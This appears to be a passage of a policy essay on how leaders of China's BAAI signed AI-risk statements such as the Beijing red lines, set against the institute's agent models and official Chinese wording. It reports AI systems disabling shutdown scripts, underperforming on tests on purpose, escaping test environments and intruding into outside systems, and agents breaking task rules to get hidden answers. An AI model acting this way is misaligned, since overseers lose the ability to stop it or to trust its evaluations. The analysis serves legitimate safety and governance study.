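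Zhang and the others wrote that future systems might escape human control, and that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They also warned that terrorists might use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and that even aligned systems could disempower existing institutions. Zhang thus endorsed the central claim of his keynote five months before he gave it.

The signers wanted governments to require developers to register any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and versions that others had altered. Independent auditors would check the most advanced models, and governments would monitor large data centres.

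They also asked for red lines with a shutdown procedure. Before release, and also during training for the most advanced models, developers would have to convince regulators that their systems would not cross a red line. If a system did cross one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. That is feasible while a model runs only in its developer's data centre, but much harder for an open model, because a government can't easily check that people have deleted their copies.

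The signers' best-known demand was that leading AI developers commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and that governments fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. This would be a very large change for a typical laboratory. Suppose a laboratory spends 100 million yuan a year on AI research, of which 5 million goes to safety. To reach a third without cutting its other work, it would have to raise safety spending to 47.5 million, more than nine times as much, and its total budget to 142.5 million. To reach a third within its current budget, it would have to cut its other research by about 30%.

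The Chinese text is slightly stronger than the English. It says that AI will (将) pose an existential risk, while the English says that it "may". The difference is smaller than it looks, because a risk of disaster does not mean that the disaster will happen. The Chinese also says that developers must prove their case to obtain regulators' approval (批准), which sounds more like a licence than the English request that they demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction". It is unclear which version Zhang read more closely, or whether he noticed the differences.

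### Beijing: five red lines

The second meeting, on 10–11 March 2024, produced the statement with the most support from BAAI. Zhang, Huang and Wang all signed it, and so did Yang Yaodong, under his university title. They accepted that unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The signers then set out the red lines that the Oxford statement had left undefined. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) groups them under five headings:

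- *Replication or improvement:* a system must not be able to make copies or better versions of itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The rule also covers building new systems that are at least as capable.
- *Power seeking:* no system should act to increase its power and influence "unduly".
- *Weapons:* no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
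- *Cyberattacks:* no system should be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- *Deception:* no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross the other lines.

The lines on copying, hacking and deception cover what a system is able to do, while the line on power seeking covers what it does, which is harder to test. An examiner can ask a model to break into a practice network and see whether it succeeds, but a model that has never sought power may not have had a good opportunity. The word "unduly" makes the power-seeking line harder still to apply, because an agent that asks for more computing time to finish a job is also gaining a little power.

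The first line bans recursive self-improvement only when it happens without human approval and help. A laboratory could let an AI design its successor as long as a person approved each step, even if that person no longer understood the design. Liu and colleagues, including Huang, had described nearly the same problem in 2021. Signing the Beijing statement therefore doesn't commit anyone to stopping an intelligence explosion that people have approved.

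The Beijing statement's red line on deception is much narrower than the rule Zhang gave the Financial Times three months later. It only covers deception that would undermine tests for the other four red lines, so a model could mislead a customer without crossing it.

Enforcement would begin at the national level, with countries registering models and training runs above certain thresholds and developers having to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. But access to global markets would depend on an international audit of whether each country's rules were good enough. The endorsement from the heads of a state-backed Chinese laboratory was notable because the audit would let outsiders judge Chinese regulation.

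The signers in Beijing repeated the demand for a third and extended it from "leading" developers, the term used at Oxford, to AI developers in general and government funders. This version plainly covers an institute like BAAI. Huang and Wang, who had not signed at Oxford, endorsed the figure by signing in Beijing.

Political risk probably did not discourage the signers much. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, which they would hardly have planned to do if the text defied the government. According to the organisers, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but the meeting was private, and enthusiasm for the statement does not commit the officials to enforcing it.

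### Venice: who pays for safety

Zhang, Wang and Yang signed again in Venice in September 2024, but Huang did not. The statement's central idea was that AI safety is a global public good. People can benefit from a public good without paying for it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A method that prevents loss of control would benefit every country, whichever one paid for the research. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay, and together they may spend too little.

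The signers asked states to make agreements and set up institutions to prepare for AI emergencies. They wanted developers to be required to give their own country's authorities evidence that their systems would not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing. They also asked for more money for safety and for research into verification, the ways to check that a developer or a government is telling the truth about its systems.

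A promise not to build something means little if nobody can check it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* describes an international body that could set standards and help countries check one another, with penalties such as loss of market access. National authorities would do the first checks, so a laboratory in Beijing would report to Chinese officials rather than foreign ones. The signers thought states would eventually have to go further.

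They also wrote that loss of human control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", in a passage that Futurism quotes. The phrase includes extinction without naming it, and people could sign it with quite different disasters in mind.

### Why BAAI was missing in Shanghai

None of BAAI's leaders signed the statement from the next meeting, held in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. Its roughly thirty signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a separate account by a Beijing consultancy whose chief executive signed, also names no one from BAAI among the main signatories. Another version of the IDAIS site may mislead readers who check its biographies, because it marks only Fu Ying, a former diplomat, as a Shanghai signatory and leaves out Hinton.

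The Shanghai statement called for safety checks by developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI points out that the earlier statements put most of the danger in the future, whereas this one says that some existing systems already undermine their creators' attempts to control them. There is no sign that disagreement kept BAAI's leaders from taking part, but if it did, they most likely objected to this claim about existing systems.

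The hosts may be part of the explanation. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, organised the Shanghai meeting with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Seven signatories there gave a Shanghai affiliation, compared with one signatory of the Beijing statement and four in Venice. Hosts tend to invite people they know, which could easily have left fewer places for others. But being based in Beijing was not an obstacle by itself, since Xue Lan, Ya-Qin Zhang and two people from a government-affiliated research academy in Beijing also signed.

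The United States put BAAI on its export restriction list in March 2025, four months before the Shanghai statement. It had listed Zhipu that January, and nobody from Zhipu signed in Shanghai either, although people from the company had signed both 2024 statements. This suggests that the listings may have played a part. They don't forbid conversation, but unpublished technical information can count as an export, and a cautious organiser or lawyer might have preferred to avoid the question. The listings don't explain why Zeng Yi, who had signed all three earlier statements, was also missing.

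A change in priorities would be a more serious explanation, because it would mean BAAI's leaders had become less willing to talk about extreme risk. That June, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was promoting innovation, and that motivation in China to address catastrophic risks might be limited. But Carnegie was discussing China's new AI safety association, not BAAI. Many other Chinese scientists also signed in Shanghai.

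Two months later, in September 2025, Huang was among the first people to sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly. Its *Individual Signatories* page lists him as BAAI's chairman. BAAI and Zhipu, under its new name Z.ai, signed too. One of the organisers was the executive director of CHAI, the Berkeley research centre that had helped to run the Oxford meeting. This is better evidence, and it shows that neither the export listing nor a loss of interest stopped BAAI's chairman from joining a public campaign with Americans about the dangers of AI. But signing a statement is easier than spending four days in technical discussions, so the listing could still have affected the Shanghai meeting.

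With only four meetings held by then, chance also can't be ruled out as the reason all three were absent. Huang had missed Venice six months after signing in Beijing, and that absence needs no special explanation. If Zhang, Huang and Wang each had an even chance of attending any meeting, independently of one another, all three would miss one meeting in eight on average. Their decisions may not have been independent, since a clash with a single event at the institute could have kept both Huang and Wang away.

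The local hosts are the best-supported explanation, because the list shows a shift towards Shanghai institutions. The export listing is a possible explanation, but only the timing and Zhipu's absence support it. A general loss of concern at BAAI is the least likely, given what Huang signed that September. Wang may have become less concerned, however, having signed twice in 2024 and now rarely mentioning loss of control.

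### The later statements

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the only one of these texts that BAAI is known to have signed as an institution, though it is unclear when it joined. The signers warn that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively and that meaningful human control may become harder to keep. They ask governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* explains that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific line. By signing, BAAI therefore supported setting limits without endorsing particular ones, and asked governments rather than laboratories to agree on them.

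The fifth dialogue took place in London on 17–19 April 2026. It is unclear whether anyone from BAAI signed the resulting declaration. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the four scientists who founded the series and refers to many others. The focus had also shifted from AI escaping human control to people misusing it. According to the full text, which Tsinghua AIR published in both languages, the signers expected people with very limited resources to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly and mentioned loss of control only as one of the wider risks ahead.

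The London text shows how difficult the earlier red lines are to enforce. The signers wrote that some frontier systems could now carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. These abilities come very close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, and may cross it. The Oxford signers had called for immediate shutdown if a line was crossed, but the London signers asked for testing before release, delays where necessary, and identity checks for users of the most dangerous models. These demands are more practical, and perhaps more likely to succeed, but they allow systems that the Beijing signers had wanted to prevent.

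### What a signature shows

A signature shows that someone was willing to be publicly associated with a text, though he might have written it differently. The participants at the dialogues negotiate their statements, and the published version contains what enough of them could accept. Outsiders don't know whether Huang argued for the line on self-improvement or whether Wang thought it too strict.

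Zhang was less demanding about safety spending when he spoke for himself than in the joint statement he signed. Within weeks of signing the demand in Beijing that developers spend a third on safety, he suggested on a panel that they might spend 10% or 15%. He may have supported a third as an ideal and thought the lower figure achievable, or he may have accepted a number that other people wanted.

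BAAI's leaders left no comments beside their names in the dialogues' lists of signatories, so the lists don't show whether they had reservations. Some signers of another statement made their reservations public. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a call for international coordination on the speed of automated AI research. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed but wrote that he did not know what form the necessary tools should take, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counts 1,134 signatories, of whom only 70 left a public comment.

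A joint statement also doesn't show which danger worries a signer most, or how worried they are. The Oxford statement lists misinformation, terrorism, loss of control and the weakening of institutions together in one paragraph. Huang, who calls AI scary, and Wang, who talks mostly about robots spilling hot water, gave the Beijing statement the same support.

Repeated signatures are more informative, especially when they come from separate campaigns. Huang signed texts organised by three different groups between March 2023 and September 2025 and defended the first years later, which is hard to explain as politeness at one meeting. Zhang's three signatures all come from the dialogues, but his speeches and interviews support them. Wang's two signatures also come from the dialogues. He gave both in his first seven months as director, and his interviews since then add little to them.

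## Warnings compared with the institute's model building

To act on their warnings, BAAI's leaders would mostly have to build fewer models, test them more thoroughly or stop giving them away. There is little public evidence that the institute has done any of these things. But BAAI is not one of the world's leading developers, and some of the statements its leaders signed contained no demands that applied to it.

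### From WuDao to AREX

BAAI became widely known for WuDao, one of China's first series of large language models. The institute has since moved from text towards images, video, robots and agents.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| WuDao 2.0 | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | Text and images |
| Aquila | June 2023 | 7 billion in the first version | Text |
| Emu3 | 2024 | About 8 billion | Text, images and video |
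| Emu3.5 | October 2025 | 34 billion | Text, images and video |
| AREX | July 2026 | 4 billion and 122 billion | Online research |
| AREX-2 | September 2026 | 27 billion | Research, programming and machine learning |

WuDao 2.0 had by far the most parameters, but it used only a small share of them for each piece of text, so it was less capable than its size suggests. BAAI no longer competes on size. In January 2026 Wang Zhongyuan said the competition was "no longer about how large the parameters are", according to Zhang Xinyue of TMTPost (2026).

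By the time *Nature* published BAAI's work on Emu3 in early 2026, the institute had released a larger successor. BAAI trained the newer model on about 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which the model divides text, images and video. Most of the tokens came from 63 million internet videos that would take about 790 years to watch, according to *Emu3.5* (2025).

BAAI usually gives its models away. It let companies download Aquila and use it commercially, and it has put Emu3.5 and both of the first AREX models online for anyone to download. In June 2025 it released RoboBrain 2.0, a model meant to control humanoid robots, as open source, according to The Express Tribune (2025). A year later it presented RoboBrain Orca, a newer model for robots, and Physis-v0.1. BAAI describes Physis-v0.1 as the world's first general world foundation model, according to CGTN (2026).

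The institute built its newest language-based models on Alibaba's Qwen models rather than training them from scratch. Emu3.5 started from Qwen3, and the AREX models from later versions. Much of their skill with language therefore comes from Alibaba, which matters when judging how much BAAI itself adds to the danger.

*AREX-2* (Qian, Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares BAAI's latest agent with leading systems. The agent won medals in 81.8% of its attempts at a set of machine learning competitions, compared with 72.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On open-ended programming problems, it scored 70.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.4. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it scored 84.0 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 91.2.

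The medal result makes AREX-2 look better than it is, because the agent could consult written guides to machine learning as it worked. The Qwen model it started from won medals in 28.8% of attempts without those guides and extra rounds of work, and in 68.2% with them. Qian and colleagues do not say that the rival systems had the same help. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. BAAI can come close to the leading developers, or beat them, on tasks it has trained for, but it is clearly behind them in general ability.

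### What the pause asked BAAI to stop

The letter that Huang Tiejun signed in March 2023 called for a six-month pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. BAAI had nothing close to that, so the pause did not apply to its work. Its release of Aquila in June, in the middle of the proposed six months, was consistent with the letter.

BAAI's own training runs seem to have used less computation than GPT-4's, even long after GPT-4's release. By a common rule of thumb, the number of calculations in a training run is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Emu3.5 this is 6 × 34 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2.7 × 10²⁴. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵, roughly seven times as much. Including Alibaba's training of Qwen3, which Emu3.5 builds on, would raise Emu3.5's total considerably, but BAAI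 did not do that training.

The letter set its threshold by how powerful a model was, though, not by how many calculations went into it, and developers now get far more ability out of a small model. AREX-2 is almost certainly better at programming and research than the GPT-4 of 2023. A permanent pause would by now apply to BAAI as well.

Huang's signature therefore required no sacrifice from his institute at the time. A pause might even have helped BAAI catch up with the leading laboratories while they stood still. This makes the letter weaker evidence of his sincerity than it first appears. It is still some evidence, because he publicly endorsed a limit that critics could later have quoted against BAAI, and he was still defending it two years later.

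### How much of the work is on safety

BAAI's spending on safety is unclear, so outsiders can't compare it with the 10% or 15% that Zhang Hongjiang suggested, or with the one-third that its leaders endorsed in Beijing. Its releases give only a rough idea. ITBear's *2026北京智源大会启幕* (2026), a report on BAAI's conference that June, covers ten main projects: five large models, four agents and FlagOS, software that lets AI models run on many makes of chip.

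One of the ten, the agent that identifies harmful proteins, is plainly a safety project. It simulates attacks to find weaknesses in biosecurity and combines computer work with laboratory experiments.

One project in ten happens to match Zhang's lower figure, but that figure is a share of spending, and the protein agent may well have cost far less than a model trained on centuries of video. The agent also protects against people who misuse biology, not against an AI that escapes control. By this crude measure, BAAI would have needed three or four such projects to reach a third.

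Comparing BAAI with its counterpart in Shanghai supports Logogram's criticism that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed process for managing the risks of the most advanced models. They also published the results of risk tests on Chinese and foreign models, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025). The Shanghai researchers used testing software from the British government's AI safety institute.

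Elmgren and his co-authors describe BAAI mainly as a convener and a hub for technical development in Beijing. They list it as a member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that began in February 2025. Membership doesn't show much, because in October 2025 the association had no budget or dedicated staff and its work was mostly international diplomacy.

BAAI can respond to the criticism by pointing to Yang Yaodong's research on alignment. It also runs FlagEval, a platform for evaluating large models, though evaluation helps with safety only where it tests for harmful behaviour as well as ability. In 2024 the institute helped hold the meeting that produced the Beijing red lines.

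The institute's annual conference also covers safety. In June 2026 Whitfield Diffie spoke there about the need to confine agents more strongly, according to HyperAI's *From Wudao to Wujie*. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, warned that developers may specify the wrong reward.

BAAI contributes to AI safety by bringing people together, and the red lines may have had more influence than most research papers. But Diffie and Barto do not work for BAAI, and a good talk about confining agents puts no limits on the agents that the institute released the same day. BAAI does some substantive safety work, but nothing public suggests that it makes up close to a third of what the institute does.

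### What BAAI tested in its newest models

The experiments in *Emu3.5*, *AREX* (2026) and *AREX-2* include no tests for deception, self-replication or dangerous capabilities such as hacking. *Emu3.5* tests how well its model makes and edits images, tells stories, explains practical tasks and plans a robot's movements. *AREX* and *AREX-2* test research, reasoning and tool use, and *AREX-2* also tests programming and machine learning.

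The omission stands out most for AREX, which its developers call a "recursively self-improving" agent. Zhang, Huang and Wang had all signed a statement setting a red line against systems that improve themselves without explicit human approval and help, although AREX improves its answers rather than itself.

It works in two loops. In the inner loop, the agent searches the web and drafts an answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100. If the score is too low, the outer loop reviews the work. It either keeps the reliable findings and sends the agent to look for what is missing, or discards everything and starts again. This raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 71.4% to 82.5%. The model's parameters don't change, so the agent is no more capable when it begins the next question.

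AREX-2 is somewhat closer to the kind of self-improvement that BAAI's leaders have warned about. Qian and colleagues trained it on records of another agent that spent hours improving machine learning models and programs. They divide an agent's total improvement into two parts:

total improvement ≈ average gain per productive round × number of productive rounds

An agent can raise its score further by learning more from each attempt or by working longer before it stops improving. AREX-2 is good at working longer. On the programming problems, its score rose from 54.4 after one hour to 70.7 after five, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, stopped at 44.7 after two hours.

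AREX-2 could therefore help to build its successor, and Qian and colleagues end by proposing to train the model on records of its own work. This would not cross the Beijing red line, because people would still decide when to train and what to release. But it would be a modest form of the recursive self-improvement that Zhang called frightening.

Some of BAAI's methods bear on safety. For AREX-2, the team discarded training examples in which the agent broke task rules, for instance by working out hidden answers or exposing passwords. The AREX team tested whether low confidence identifies mistakes, and found that about 55% of wrong answers had confidence scores below 60. Emu3.5's developers combined several kinds of reward so that the model could not do well just by exploiting one of them.

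These are sensible precautions against cheating and overconfidence, but they do not show whether a finished agent would mislead its operators, break into a computer or copy itself to another one. Self-replication is worth testing even in a small model, because a 27-billion-parameter model can run on a single powerful server and so could run undetected in many more places than one that needs a data centre.

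BAAI may have run such tests without publishing them, or judged that its agents were too weak to need them. A model of this size might also fall below the Beijing statement's thresholds for registration. But the signers wanted developers to show that their systems were safe, and outsiders learn nothing from unpublished tests. BAAI could have followed its leaders' advice with little effort by publishing a few pages of results.

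### Can BAAI consistently build and warn?

A laboratory can build AI and warn about it without hypocrisy if it has a good reason to build. One possible reason is that safety researchers need capable models to study. This is partly true, since they can't learn how a model plans a long deception by studying one that can't keep track of a long task. None of BAAI's leaders appears to have made this argument in public.

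But safety researchers need access to capable models, not necessarily new ones. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested other developers' models, and BAAI itself built AREX from a model that Alibaba had published. The defence would be more convincing if BAAI's own model reports included the safety research that was supposed to justify the models.

Zhang's 2024 argument that outsiders can inspect open models more easily is a better defence. But inspection is most valuable before release, when only a few trusted outsiders need access. If inspectors find a dangerous ability a month after release, BAAI can correct its own copy and warn users, but it can't make anyone delete copies they have already downloaded.

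BAAI's work on AREX-2 also shows how much an open model can change after release. Qian and colleagues started with a published Qwen model that won medals in 28.8% of attempts. They raised this to 81.8% with guides, more rounds and further training. Alibaba could hardly have tested for everything that other developers would later add, and BAAI has the same problem with the models it publishes. Yang's research suggests that further training can also remove good behaviour. Openly releasing an image generator is much easier to defend than openly releasing an agent that can work alone for hours.

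Another defence is that others will build AGI whatever BAAI does. Huang made a version of this argument in 2018, before he led the institute, and Zhang did so in 2025, after stepping down as chairman. Even if they are right that AGI will come eventually, its timing matters because extra years would give safety researchers more time.

The defence that others will build AGI anyway also holds only if having a careful developer among them changes how the others build it. BAAI could influence them by leading in safety methods that they copy, or by setting an example with its tests. So far the Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more of this than BAAI.

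BAAI could also say that it is behind the frontier and so adds little risk. This too is only a possible defence, though Wang has said that the institute handed pure language models over to companies. The defence describes BAAI's models largely correctly. Without AREX-2, people who wanted a dangerous agent would still have had stronger ones to choose from.

The best objection is Huang's own account of BAAI's purpose. He told The Intellectual, in the interview that Geopolitechs translated, that companies won't invest heavily in a method until someone has shown that it works. BAAI has stable funding and can take that risk. Once it has proved the method, he said, companies will follow with much larger investments. If BAAI succeeds, its effect on the frontier will be much greater than the size of its own models suggests.

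The same is true of the people BAAI trains. Moonshot AI, which came out of BAAI, made the model with the highest BrowseComp score in Qian and colleagues' comparison. It would be unfair to hold BAAI responsible for everything its former researchers build, but it can't take credit for China's leading AI companies and also claim to have little influence on them. This defence is also hard to reconcile with the previous one, because a laboratory too weak to add risk is probably too weak to make other developers careful.

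Finally, AGI may be worth the risk because its benefits could be enormous. Huang has come closest to making this argument, with his hope that AGI will be the guardian of human civilisation. If AGI is delayed, people will die of diseases that a more capable AI might have cured. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could reasonably decide to go ahead with building it.

But many of the benefits don't require AGI. BAAI's heart agent, which helps doctors read MRI scans, can't run a company or redesign itself, but it scored above 0.93 on a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The institute could build more systems like it and leave the most general ones until it knew how to control them. Huang told The Intellectual that the priority now is engineering and scaling.

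## Warnings compared with official Chinese language on AI

Like BAAI, the Chinese government both promotes AI and warns about it, and officials have a set phrase for this. On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China always gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重), so that AI, like a fine horse, can run both fast and steadily. The Chinese text of his speech is a useful baseline for judging what BAAI's leaders say.

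### What the formula commits the state to

Officials also speak of "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). Both phrases commit the state to pursuing development and security, but neither specifies what to do when the two conflict. If a laboratory had a profitable model that might be able to copy itself, an official could cite either phrase to justify releasing the model or holding it back. A rule against releasing untested models would settle the question.

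TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives the clearest sign that development usually takes priority over safety. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, promises to give the two equal weight but, in the same sentence, calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). It calls preventing risk the "starting point and end point" (出发点和落脚点), which sounds as important but is much vaguer. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes a researcher whose main example of equal weight in practice is the regulatory sandbox, which leaves companies room to make mistakes and correct them. That approach is better suited to products whose mistakes can be corrected, such as a faulty shopping assistant, than to a system that might escape control.

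*Anquan* in these texts often means social order or national security. TC260 promises prompt action against risks to the public's rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development, and only the last of these is about extinction. It also lists other countries' export controls, which could cut off China's supply of chips, among the "inherent" *anquan* risks of AI. Xi used the word just as broadly, moving in one short passage from keeping AI under human control to criticising countries that put their own security above that of others.

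Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that China wrote its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. They also judged that Beijing gave more weight to the opportunities of AI development than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice.

The official English version of the July speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026), "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", while the Chinese version gives safety and development equal weight. Foreign readers therefore see a stronger commitment to safety than Chinese readers do.

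### From unnamed risks to human survival

In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations stressed human control of AI at the Security Council (*2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). That October, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) asked all countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security". Its opening mentions "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" without describing any. In a covering letter, the ambassador asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text to the General Assembly, so it was partly a message to other governments.

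The descriptions became much more specific in September 2024, when TC260 published the first version of its framework. In it, TC260 said it could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) identifies this as the first explicit scenario of its kind in a Chinese AI safety framework.

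Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in July 2025 that humanity should always control AI, and called for more agreement on how to balance development and safety. Concordia AI, whose staff heard the speech, reported that he discussed some of these topics in more depth than the official summary does, but that nobody published his full remarks. The public record may therefore understate what he said about risk.

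The second framework came two months later. TC260 now described a sudden leap in intelligence before the system gathers resources and copies itself, and added "preventing loss of control" to the framework's principles. It also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor who wrote an official explainer, thought the document had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory linked it to the long-term survival of humanity, China Daily reported. The framework was not binding. Sheehan and Singer note that the first standards from the earlier version to take effect were for labelling AI-generated content.

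Xi himself raised the concern in July 2026, saying that AI must always remain under human control and that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. In a statement, the chair of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference asked the world's leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence" (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026).

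The OpenAI agent's intrusion into Hugging Face became public that same month, giving Chinese commentators a real case. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), on the website of the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Zhong Yan called loss of control a real risk and explained it with Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the Earth into paper clips. But Zhong wrote that refusing to develop or use AI was "by no means" (决不是) the answer.

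TC260 released its third framework on 14 September, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework includes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did badly in tests, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 also says it will study shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. Two years earlier, it had said it could not rule out certain behaviours. It now treats many of them as already happening.

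On 3 November the state planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set *anquan* standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's report *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). A life cycle runs from design to retirement, so the standards could cover systems still in training, when a dangerous ability may first appear. But they could equally be more rules on data and content. The State Council first announced plans for an AI law in 2023, so the promise to legislate is not entirely new.

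The strongest wording appeared in *Qiushi* itself on 16 November. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay signed Qing Yuan, says that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that there might even be major risks that threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage in a shorter article on 27 November, so the editors are unlikely to have let it through by accident.

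*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. But it adds that some may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 as a looser "burst" of intelligence. The warning is one sentence in a long essay that gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries. The essay shows that the subject is now respectable in the party's main theory journal, but not that policy has changed.

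### A medium-to-low priority

A year before the *Qiushi* essay, a state think tank rated the same danger, loss of control over AGI, as "medium-low priority". The rating appeared in a safety report published on 24 November 2025 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry and helps to set AI standards. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. It judged loss of control to be extremely severe, but unlikely in the near term and dependent on immature technology. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher because they were much more likely, though less serious.

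This is a sensible way to decide what inspectors should do next month, but it works badly for irreversible harms, because there may be little time left to prepare once the technology is mature and the harm is likely. CAICT partly allowed for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The ranking also predates the OpenAI agent's escape by eight months, and it is unclear whether CAICT would still call loss of control unlikely. It is still good evidence that Chinese official bodies did not share a single view. TC260, which works under the internet regulator, had made preventing loss of control a principle only two months before CAICT ranked that risk low. Wang Zhongyuan's interviews about scalding water and stopped production lines are closer to CAICT's ranking than to the warnings of BAAI's two chairmen.

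### The wording side by side

| Subject | BAAI's leaders | Official or party texts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI "may also lead to human extinction" (Zhang Hongjiang, 2024) | Major risks "threatening human survival" might appear (*Qiushi*, November 2026) |
| Loss of control | Words like "control" and "ensure" are unrealistic (Huang, June 2026) | AI must be "always under human control" (Xi, July 2026) |
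| Slowing down | A six-month pause in training the most powerful systems (letter signed by Huang, 2023) | "By no means" refuse to develop AI (*Qiushi*'s website, July 2026) |
| International cooperation | Access to global markets should depend on an international audit of each country's rules (statement signed by Zhang, Huang and Wang, 2024) | Each country may choose its own way of governing AI (*Qiushi*, November 2026) |

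The two columns are closest on extinction. "Threatening human survival" is a little softer than "extinction", since something can threaten survival without ending it, but both Zhang and Qing Yuan say only that the outcome is possible. Unlike Zhang's 2024 keynote, Qing Yuan also gives a reason a capable system might do harm, which is that its goals may come to differ from what people expect.

Huang and Xi both worry about losing control of AI, but they disagree about whether human control can be guaranteed. Xi says governments must guarantee it, and calls AI a "trusted tool". Huang had told an audience in Beijing five weeks earlier that nobody could guarantee it, and he describes AI as humanity's child. Huang's view implies that the official promise is impossible to keep, while Xi's implies that laws, monitoring and emergency plans could still keep AI under human control and that Huang has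 given up too early.

The warnings differ most from official Chinese statements on slowing AI down. TC260's "one-click control" would let operators stop a system, but would do little good if they could decide not to use it. The statement that Zhang signed at Oxford would have required them to shut down every copy of any system that crossed a red line. The pause letter went further because it applied before anything had gone wrong. The closest official Chinese text is the Shanghai chair's request for "prudence", which sets no limit and is addressed to leading companies, many of them American. The Straits Times links to a report that Global Times, a state newspaper, had attacked Anthropic's appeal to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic.

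Some people closer to the state than BAAI have nevertheless proposed ways to suspend some AI work. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the law to let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. A November 2025 report from the World Internet Conference, which the internet regulator organises, proposed international emergency procedures that include suspending risky experiments. Zeng Yi, who once ran BAAI's ethics centre, co-led that report. Both proposals apply only once there is a specific danger, so Huang went further by signing a call for a general pause.

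Everyone in the table supports international cooperation, but they agree less than that suggests. Qing Yuan wants countries to build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be realistic, but it postpones work on the danger to human survival, even though the essay describes advanced systems as changing faster than governments can respond. The Beijing signers wanted to start with the dangerous systems. Their international audit is also hard to reconcile with Qing Yuan's insistence that nobody should impose a single model of regulation on sovereign states.

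The nearest official counterpart to the audit is probably a plan that the World AI Conference released in 2025, which proposed safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. Concordia AI found no public body responsible for carrying it out. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Donald Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, though the Chinese record of the meeting gives little more detail, according to jacquesthibs.

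### Borrowed phrases and earlier warnings

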